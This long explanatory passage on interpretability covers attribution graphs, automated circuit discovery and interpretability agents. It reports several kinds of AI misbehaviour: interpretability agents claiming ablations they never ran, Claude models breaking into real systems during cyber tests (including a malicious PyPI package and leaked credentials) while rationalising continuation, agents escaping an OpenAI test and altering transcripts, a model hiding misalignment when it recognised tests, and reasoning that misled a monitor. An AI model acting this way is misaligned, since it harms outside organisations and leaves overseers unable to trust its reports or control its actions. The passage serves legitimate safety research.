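The graph has two main parts that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 combine to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other part finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 combine to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the two parts together give it the highest score.

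The combining happens in what the researchers call lookup-table features, which respond to a particular pair, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model needs such a step because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and is active if the total h passes a threshold. For any such feature,

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

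because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, as a detector for sums of 5 should be. Then both totals on the left pass the threshold, so at least one on the right must too. The feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not add up to 5.

Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last digit but not the size, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The first answer fits 9 + 9, which ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second.

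The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so it ends in 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

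Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had found the answer. It described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But when they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same parallel features as before. In their explanation, the model learned to add through whatever calculations reduced its errors in training, and separately learned to describe addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Its account of the method was therefore plausible but did not report its own computation.

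The evidence is good that Haiku does not carry the 1 as it claims, but weaker that lookup tables are the best description of what it does. In an August 2025 review, researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, note that other work on addition found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. The researchers suggest that transcoders can break up such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts broadly compatible, with their features acting as coarse and fine versions of the same method.

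Addition also shows how easily researchers can mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues used examples of ordinary text to label the 6-and-9 feature, and mistook it for one that detects sums ending in 5. They found the mistake only because they could check all 10,000 sums. Researchers can't check every possible input for a feature that seems to represent a harmful request or an unfamiliar name.

### How much the graphs leave out

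Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says the same limit applies to short, simple prompts, each of which takes a few hours of human effort to analyze.

Some of what a graph fails to explain appears in it as errors. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, a graph from the model's largest cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% started at errors along the way. A graph that used an ordinary transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 on the same prompt.

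Unusual prompts can be much harder to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitalization and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Cases like this are often the ones developers would most want explained.

Other gaps come from how the researchers simplify a graph. When the model adds numbers, many features just indicate that the text is about mathematics or make the model more likely to output a number. Lindsey and colleagues call these circuits "boring" and leave them out of their diagrams, though the model could not answer without them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how well the simplified diagrams would reproduce the output, so the Dallas diagram has no score comparable to the name circuit's 87% faithfulness.

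The graphs also include only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented "Michael Batkin", researchers have to add the suppressed features to the graph by hand, which they can do only if they already suspect that these features matter.

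To test whether the replacement model works in the same way as the original, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The agreement got steadily worse over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but not a reliable way to calculate what a change would do several layers later.

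Training the replacement to match the original model's output more closely does not necessarily make its output easier to trace. Researchers in the joint review fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score, which measures how much of the output can be traced to the prompt through readable features, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

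### Why heads attend where they do

Because attention is held fixed, a graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. This seems to matter little in the Dallas example, but for other prompts it leaves out the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally". For the Mary sentence, such a graph would show that heads copied "Mary" but not how the repeated "John" led them to attend to "Mary", which is most of what Wang and colleagues discovered.

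Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to fill this gap. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vectors at the current position q and the source position k as sums of features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q W_{QK}\, x_k^{\top} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(w^{\text{dec}}_i W_{QK}\, w^{\text{dec}\,\top}_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

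Each pair shows how much one feature at the current position and one at the source raised or lowered the score. For the second "Aunt", the important heads respond to names in general, and especially to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from these heads' calculation, the model predicted other typical names for aunts. They had to change 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from adjusting, which is another sign of self-repair.

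The method also better explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because attention heads copied "B". The new analysis showed that these heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and that moving this feature to another option made the model choose that option. But the central step, how the model computed which answer was correct, is still unexplained because errors hid it.

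When Haiku is asked whether 18 + 5 is 23, some attention heads respond if the numbers fit together and others respond if they don't. The same heads do this when the question is whether a banana is yellow or red. Haiku does not seem to compute the sum and compare it with 23, so checking an answer and producing one appear to use different mechanisms, and a graph of one may not explain the other.

The method still does not automatically show why a head gave little weight to other positions, even though each position's weight depends on how its score compares with the scores at all the others. It also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, because transcoders for attention layers built up too much error. This makes the steps through MLP layers nonlinear, and the influences through them may hold only for the one prompt.

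### A test on a known mechanism

Since nobody knows Haiku's real mechanisms, it helps to test the method on a mechanism researchers already partly understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes such a test, in which GPT-2 small has to choose a later year. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active on each token, and reached 59% token accuracy. They then built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely next tokens.

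To compare these features with the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had found, they calculated how each feature changed the scores of all possible end years for about 100 different start years. The match was partial:

| Feature | When it is active | What it does to the end year |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for "18" | nearly all start years | raises years after 12, especially after 60 |
| Narrow range | start years 6 to 14 | raises years from 10 to about 30, lowers later ones |
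| Single year | start year 11 only | raises years around 11 |
| Low numbers | start years below 27 | raises low years, lowers high ones |
| Parity | odd start years | raises even years, lowers odd ones |

The first feature promotes late years but barely depends on the start year, so it would still promote 62 when the start year is 1790. The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison. The Goodfire team describes the low-number feature as the opposite of what the task requires.

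That judgement depends on the target. Hanna and colleagues scored the model on whether it chose any later year, and by that standard a preference for low or even numbers is a distraction. But GPT-2 small's probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start year, and a feature that favours low years after 1711 could help produce that drop. Another feature promotes multiples of five. The original circuit could not explain why the model prefers one later year to another, and features like these may be part of the reason.

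The method found relevant features without the long series of patching experiments that the original study needed. But the team selected features from a single prompt and calculated their effects on the logits without intervening on the model. For several features, the ordinary texts that activated them most strongly suggested a different role than the calculated effects did, and the team could not explain why.

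Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A trace can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. This is a general drawback of using one prompt, but a trace is still suited to explaining a single output, provided that it records what the model did.

### Changing one word

If a graph or list of features describes how a model handles a sentence, most of that description should usually stay the same when the wording changes slightly. Ladner and Althoff tested this in September 2026 on GPT-2 and four other open models. They replaced one word with a synonym from a standard dictionary database and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In a harsher test, a language model rewrote the whole sentence. The table shows roughly how many of the 20 features stayed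 the same, calculated from the average overlap scores.

| Model | Sparse autoencoder, one synonym | Transcoder, one synonym | Sparse autoencoder, full rewrite | Transcoder, full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | not tested | 7 | not tested |

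Replacing one word with a synonym changed between 2 and 9 of the 20 leading features on average. In the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, only about 9 remained. Other synonyms might change more features, so even fewer could remain in the true worst case. In one example, the leading features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to ones about workplace culture, so a safety check that relied on those features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

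But some of this change may be correct. The underlying model's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and an accurate description should change when the computation does. A feature that detects a particular word should also disappear when that word does. The overlap scores do not distinguish these cases from failures of the replacement network.

Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the second problem by calculating a guaranteed upper limit on how far a replacement network can stray from the model's values across a set of inputs that includes the paraphrases. For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers, and searches for inputs that produce large gaps confirmed that it was real. Retraining GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with these limits in mind reduced the guaranteed gap by about 90%. Even then, they could prove only two or three of the 20 leading features stable,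 which they attribute to the instability of GPT-2 itself.

These tests cover separate replacement networks for each layer, not whole attribution graphs. In a graph, error terms correct the replacement for each prompt. Ladner and Althoff object that this partly defeats the purpose of the replacement, which was to capture the model's mechanism. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such replacements among the field's open problems.

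The objection is less serious for an explanation of one output, which only has to hold for that prompt. However, a claim such as "the model worked out the state first" suggests that the model would do the same on a reworded question. To support that, researchers would have to trace reworded questions too, or test the middle step on them directly.

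## How much work one prediction takes

To explain one prediction, researchers have to decide which of the model's internal values to examine. Even GPT-2 small produces more than half a million of them for the Mary sentence.

### Counting the values

Each attention head produces one output at each position, so 144 heads and 14 positions give 2,016 head outputs. Each attention weight links a position to itself or to an earlier one. The first token has one such link, the second has two and the last has 14, which adds up to 105 per head:

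$$144 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 14) = 144 \times 105 = 15{,}120$$

The model's 36,864 neurons also run at each of the 14 positions, which gives 516,096 activations. The prediction comes from the last position only, so the twelfth layer's neurons can't affect it at the other 13. That leaves 476,160 activations that could matter.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with public weights in 2024, has 126 layers, each with 128 heads and 53,248 neurons. The table repeats the count for this model, assuming that its tokenizer also splits the sentence into 14 tokens. The last column adds a 500-token answer, which brings the total to 513 positions because the model reads back every token of its answer except the last.

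| Quantity | GPT-2 small, 14 tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, 14 tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, 14 tokens and a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | 2,016 | 225,792 | 8.3 million |
| Attention weights | 15,120 | 1.7 million | 2.1 billion |
| Neuron activations | 516,096 | 93.9 million | 3.4 billion |

Each token of the answer is a new prediction, with its own list of probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

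$$p(t_1, \dots, t_{500}) = \prod_{k=1}^{500} p(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

The software that runs the model usually picks each token at random from the model's list, then adds it to the text. A different tenth token changes every list after it.

Explaining all 500 tokens of the answer should take less than 500 times the work of explaining one, because later predictions reuse values computed at earlier positions. An explanation of what the model computed at token 40 still holds when the model uses those values at token 400. But a method that explained 99% of tokens correctly would still get about five of the 500 wrong, and one of those could be the token where the answer started to go in an unexpected direction.

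### Which values to keep

The values that matter depend on the question. A neuron that raises the logits of both names equally helps explain why "Mary" gets a probability of 70% in the milk sentence, but not why "Mary" is more likely than "John".

The choice of test also affects which heads seem important. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reran some of the name-circuit experiments with new software. When they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a different sentence, the three name movers lowered the logit difference more than any other heads. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. Someone pruning the model would therefore keep all three heads if they used the first test but discard them if they used the second.

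### Hours of human work

Researchers rarely publish how long they spent studying a circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes such projects as typically needing substantial time and several researchers, but gives no hours. The team behind the name circuit reported that one member spent an hour thinking up sentences to trick the model, but this was one small step, and any total for the whole project would be a guess.

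In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda described a hypothetical researcher with 1,000 hours to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small. Nanda wanted to turn as much of that researcher's work as possible into code, but did not report having spent that time or predict that it would be enough.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a few hours of human effort per short prompt. This covers the time spent reading the attribution graph, but not the time spent building the tools that produce it.

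If "a few hours" per graph means three, making a separate graph for each token of a 500-token answer would take about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. It could take less time because neighbouring tokens would share many steps. It could also take more, because the later tokens follow hundreds of words and Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

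### Automatic circuit discovery

Some of this work is repetitive enough to hand to a program. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts that produce it and a way to score it. They choose the units to study, such as heads and MLP layers. Then they patch one connection after another until only the important ones remain. The team's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step:

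1. Start with every connection in the model, and with a second set of prompts in which the behaviour is absent.
2. Begin at the output and take each connection that leads into it. Replace what the connection carries with its value on the second set of prompts.
3. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from the full model's. If the change is below a threshold, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
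4. Move back to the next part and repeat, until no parts are left.

In symbols, with G for the full model, H for what remains of it and c for the connection, ACDC removes c if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus c) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

On the task of choosing a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. Automating the search still saves researchers work, because a program can run 32,000 such tests without anyone deciding what to try next. The later paper *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports circuits in GPT-2 that match the full model as well as earlier ones did, with less than half as many connections.

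The algorithm still depends on choices people make beforehand. On the name task, it missed the negative name movers when Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by logit difference, because removing those heads improves the score. With KL divergence it found them, but only at very low thresholds, which also kept many other connections. On two tiny transformers with known mechanisms, ACDC performed perfectly when it replaced the values of removed connections with zeros, but badly when it replaced them with values from other inputs. In one case, the order in which it tested the connections also changed the result.

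ACDC also cannot explain what the parts of a circuit do, a task Conmy and colleagues left to researchers. It could show that an S-inhibition head connects to a name mover, but not that the connection carries the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues needed specially altered sentences to discover that, whereas ACDC compares the same two sets of prompts throughout.

### Agents that form and test hypotheses

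An AI agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, might also do the interpretation. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 tiny transformers in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* The agent received a transformer's circuit and had to explain each part. The researchers knew the right answers because each transformer imitates a short program written by hand.

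For each part, the agent looks at attention patterns and activations, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, it proposes another role, up to three times. In a trial on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, the agent first guessed that head 16.1 was one of the main heads carrying the third number to the last token. Removing the head had no effect. The agent then guessed that the head was a backup. When it removed the head together with two others that carry the same number, accuracy fell much further.

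The table shows how the agent did with three different models. The first four columns of results are for the tiny transformers.

| Model behind the agent | Part roles correct | Tasks identified | Code that ran without errors | Cost per circuit | Parts correct in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 | 6 of 10 |
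| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 | 1 of 10 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent chose from five categories and would have scored 44% by always choosing the most common one. When it had to describe a part in its own words, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. At 79% accuracy, an agent would misclassify five or six of the name circuit's 26 heads.

Gemini was the best at identifying tasks in the tiny transformers and by far the worst in Llama-3-8B. It often mistook parts that only correlate with the answer for parts that cause it. For example, one late MLP layer strongly raises the logit of the right sum, but removing it hardly affects accuracy. A good score on toy circuits is therefore weak evidence that an agent can explain a real circuit. Companies have since released stronger models, so the error rates are probably lower now.

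The costs are reported API charges. The average circuit had about two parts, so the charge was 21 to 91 cents per part. At that price, describing every head and neuron would cost $7,700 to $33,500 for GPT-2 small and $1.4 million to $6.1 million for Llama 3.1 405B. A large AI company could afford these totals, but they are estimates and probably too low, since parts of real models are harder to explain than parts of toy ones. They also cover only a general description of each part, not its role in a particular sentence.

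It is harder to know whether the agent's explanation rests on evidence, because an agent can describe the task correctly without studying the mechanism. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

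When a circuit has already been published, an agent can take another shortcut by recalling it from memory. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built on Claude Opus 4.1, explained the parts of six known circuits, using an average of 14 tool calls per part. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit directly, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, with a few mistakes. To test whether the agent used its experiments, they mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Its accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 70% of the results were scrambled. Memory therefore can't explain all of the agent's accuracy, but how much it contributed is unknown.

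Sometimes the published answer was doubtful. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The researchers therefore proposed a check that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. On this test, the agent's groups of heads were better than random groups in all five circuits, but on average worse than human experts' groups.

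Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, let agents choose the hypotheses as well. The agents studied how models respond when a text attributes a false belief to someone, such as James believing that the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then asks what James believes. They found that switching off a single head in Pythia-1B cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% and hardly affected predictions on ordinary text. Finding this kind of result used to take a research team. The result is useful, but it describes average accuracy and does not explain the model's answer to any one question about James.

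Agents may also misreport their work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. The speaker argues that automation will not advance the field unless the checking is automated too, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to verify the automated checkers. It is also unclear how much agents gain from looking inside a model. According to Barez and colleagues, one study found no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools over testing the model's behaviour from outside.

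### Whether a person could check the result

If machine labour becomes cheap and reliable, the 1,500 hours matter much less. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that useful progress on automated interpretability is likely if a machine can verify the results. An agent can then try thousands of explanations and keep the ones that pass. The essay concedes that this approach may work only for safety problems with a well-specified objective.

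A machine can check whether an explanation of one prediction reproduces the model's list of probabilities, but a table of every value in the original run would pass this check perfectly without explaining anything. Researchers therefore have to limit the length of the explanation, and then it may no longer be accurate. Variengien, who ran the causal scrubbing tests on the name circuit, similarly guessed that the 26 heads are among the best small accounts of the behaviour, and that many other paths, which nobody can describe briefly, also matter.

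More labour does not solve this problem if the model's computation has no short description. According to inneratom-ai's measurement, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep its predictions nearly intact. If agents wrote one correct line about each neuron, a person reading one line per second would need 79 hours for a single token, far longer than the few hours Anthropic's researchers spend on a graph. Agents could summarise the lines, but then someone would have to trust the summary.

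Some researchers have lowered the goal instead. By the time Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Wiblin suggests in his introduction that finding 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to help, as long as developers also use other safeguards.

*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a different standard for explaining an AI system's prediction to a doctor who uses it. The explanation should describe what happened inside the model in medical terms, and it is good if it lets the doctor notice when something is wrong. A short explanation could meet this standard, so the doctor would not have to check thousands of neurons. But it would have to include the step where the model went wrong, and an agent that shortens the full account may be unable to identify that step.

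## What developers can and cannot say about a large model's outputs

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to aim for a full account of how a language model works, but neither now puts that goal first. They focus on narrower questions about real models, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested, and accept answers that leave most of the computation unexplained.

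### Why two teams changed their plans

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability, which means working directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI turns out well. The announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, including Conmy, who worked on the automated search for circuits, and McDougall, who worked on head 10.7. They choose problems that suit their skills and judge their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. They write that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of written reasoning (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

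*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do very well on tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. While the model ran, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represents being in an evaluation. The model then showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. The researchers did not need to trace a circuit to learn that the original scores were misleading. The 8% is approximate, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests and may have had other effects.

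Anthropic's original goal was at least as ambitious as DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. They imply that developers can't wait for a full account, not that one is impossible. Developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, but the chain of thought becomes less informative as models solve more problems without writing anything down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder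 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to find out why.

### Why Claude models attacked real systems

Anthropic's largest published investigation of this kind concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, then used credentials leaked from one of the machines that installed the package to get into a security company's database.

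Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July. Anthropic thought at the time that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

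The Mythos 5 transcript contains about 1,880 actions. Making one attribution graph per action, at three hours each, would take nearly three years of full-time work and explain only one token of each action. The investigators instead tested what the model responded to, mainly by editing the transcript at some point and rerunning the model from there.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, the investigators edited in signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route in every run, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

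They also showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only 1 in 100 of its actions. So the model could recognize the evidence, but something about the long session kept it from doing so. One factor may be momentum. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

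Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. When the investigators added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of runs in which the model went ahead fell only from 69% to 67%. The record added little because the model already considered the company real. A banner prohibiting access cut the share to 23%, and most of those runs involved only reading data. A firm note from the user cut it to zero. These results are good evidence that the attack depended on the model's assumption that it had permission.

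An internal research model stopped its attack just after it recognized the name of a real company. When the investigators reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time, and it never stopped when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. The real name apparently made stopping more likely, but the model would usually have continued anyway. Because the software draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities, even a complete account of the model could explain only why the chance of stopping was about one in 18, not why it stopped on this occasion.

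### What the internal evidence added

Until then, the investigators had only changed the models' inputs and observed their behavior. They then used two tools to look inside the models. One of them, the template lens, compares a vector from inside the model with the average vector that comes just before a given word in ordinary text. For example, a vector gets a high score for "perhaps" if it resembles those that usually come before "perhaps".

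The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes a vector in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy turns a vector h into a written description z, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what the vector really encodes, so researchers can't check the description directly. They score it by how well the second copy rebuilds the vector:

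$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{rebuilt}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average vector. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the average vector. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reach 0.6 to 0.8. A good score doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the description is true. For example, when a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

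In the incident investigation, the two tools gave these signals:

| Tool and model | What the investigators examined | How often the signal appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens, Mythos 5 | tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated | 11.6% showed uncertainty, as in "probably" | 8.2% in matched text |
| Autoencoder, Mythos 5 | 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated | 44 (19%) had descriptions saying it was real | none reported |
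| Autoencoder, Mythos 5 | 2,430 answers that denied any harm | 103 (4%) had descriptions of rationalization | none reported |
| Autoencoder, research model | 210 answers where it said it would not attack a real target, then carried on | 10 (5%) had descriptions of rationalization | no reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

The signals of rationalization are phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these may be innocent, since the model was in fact writing a justification for continuing. The 19% figure has a similar weakness. The internet was real, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognized most of the evidence that it was. The network that writes the descriptions also starts as a copy of the model, so it might have inferred that the internet was real from details in the vector.

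The internal evidence for Mythos 5 weakly suggests that what the model wrote did not fully reflect its internal state, but Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive by itself. The investigators put more trust in the chain of thought and in the models' answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is uncomfortable because the internal tools were supposed to show whether those statements were honest. The investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and they could not identify a single root cause in its training.

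Misleading reasoning can also defeat automatic monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the chain of thought from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Some investigators have not had even inconclusive internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated using about 1,300 transcripts. Henry points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts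 that METR evaluated.

Researchers have drawn firmer conclusions from autoencoders when they could check the descriptions against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that supported the hypothesis. The prompts had been translated into English, but the answers were still in the original language.

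### What the Jacobian lens shows

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists words that the model is inclined to use, either next or later in the text. A simpler method, used in TransformerLens on a sentence like the Mary sentence, applies the final readout directly to a middle layer's vector. This assumes that every layer represents things in the same way, and in early layers it usually gives nonsense. The Jacobian lens estimates what the remaining layers usually do to the vector before applying the readout.

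A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry shows how much a small change in one number of the middle vector would change one number of the final vector, at the same position or a later one. The researchers calculate these tables on 1,000 texts and average them for each layer l:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad \text{lens}(x^l_t) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{LN}(x^l_t\, J_l)\, W_U\right)$$

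The lens scores every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring ones. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told to "Count to five and introspect deeply" and only counts to five. In the middle layers, the lens also gives "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A word can appear on the list without affecting what the model does, so the researchers also alter the model's representations to see whether its behaviour changes. When they removed representations such as "fake" and "fictional", which can indicate that a model recognizes a test, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that had otherwise stayed hidden. This shows that these representations influenced its behaviour.

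The researchers compare these word representations to a "global workspace", a proposed mechanism for conscious access in the brain. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, finds the technique significant whether or not the comparison holds.

The lens leaves out most of what a model represents because most features lie outside this workspace. When the researchers suppress the workspace, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. A model may also use the same fact in two ways. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a case where an intervention disrupted a model's ability to report and reason about Spanish, but not its automatic processing of the language. The model could therefore still be using the fact that a text is in Spanish even if the word "Spanish" disappeared from the list.

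Averaging over texts can also hide what produced a particular output. Suppose a direction raises the score of "fake" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens would miss it even in a text where it determined the answer. The researchers average to separate the model's general readiness to say a word from how it uses the concept in one context, but explaining a single output requires both.

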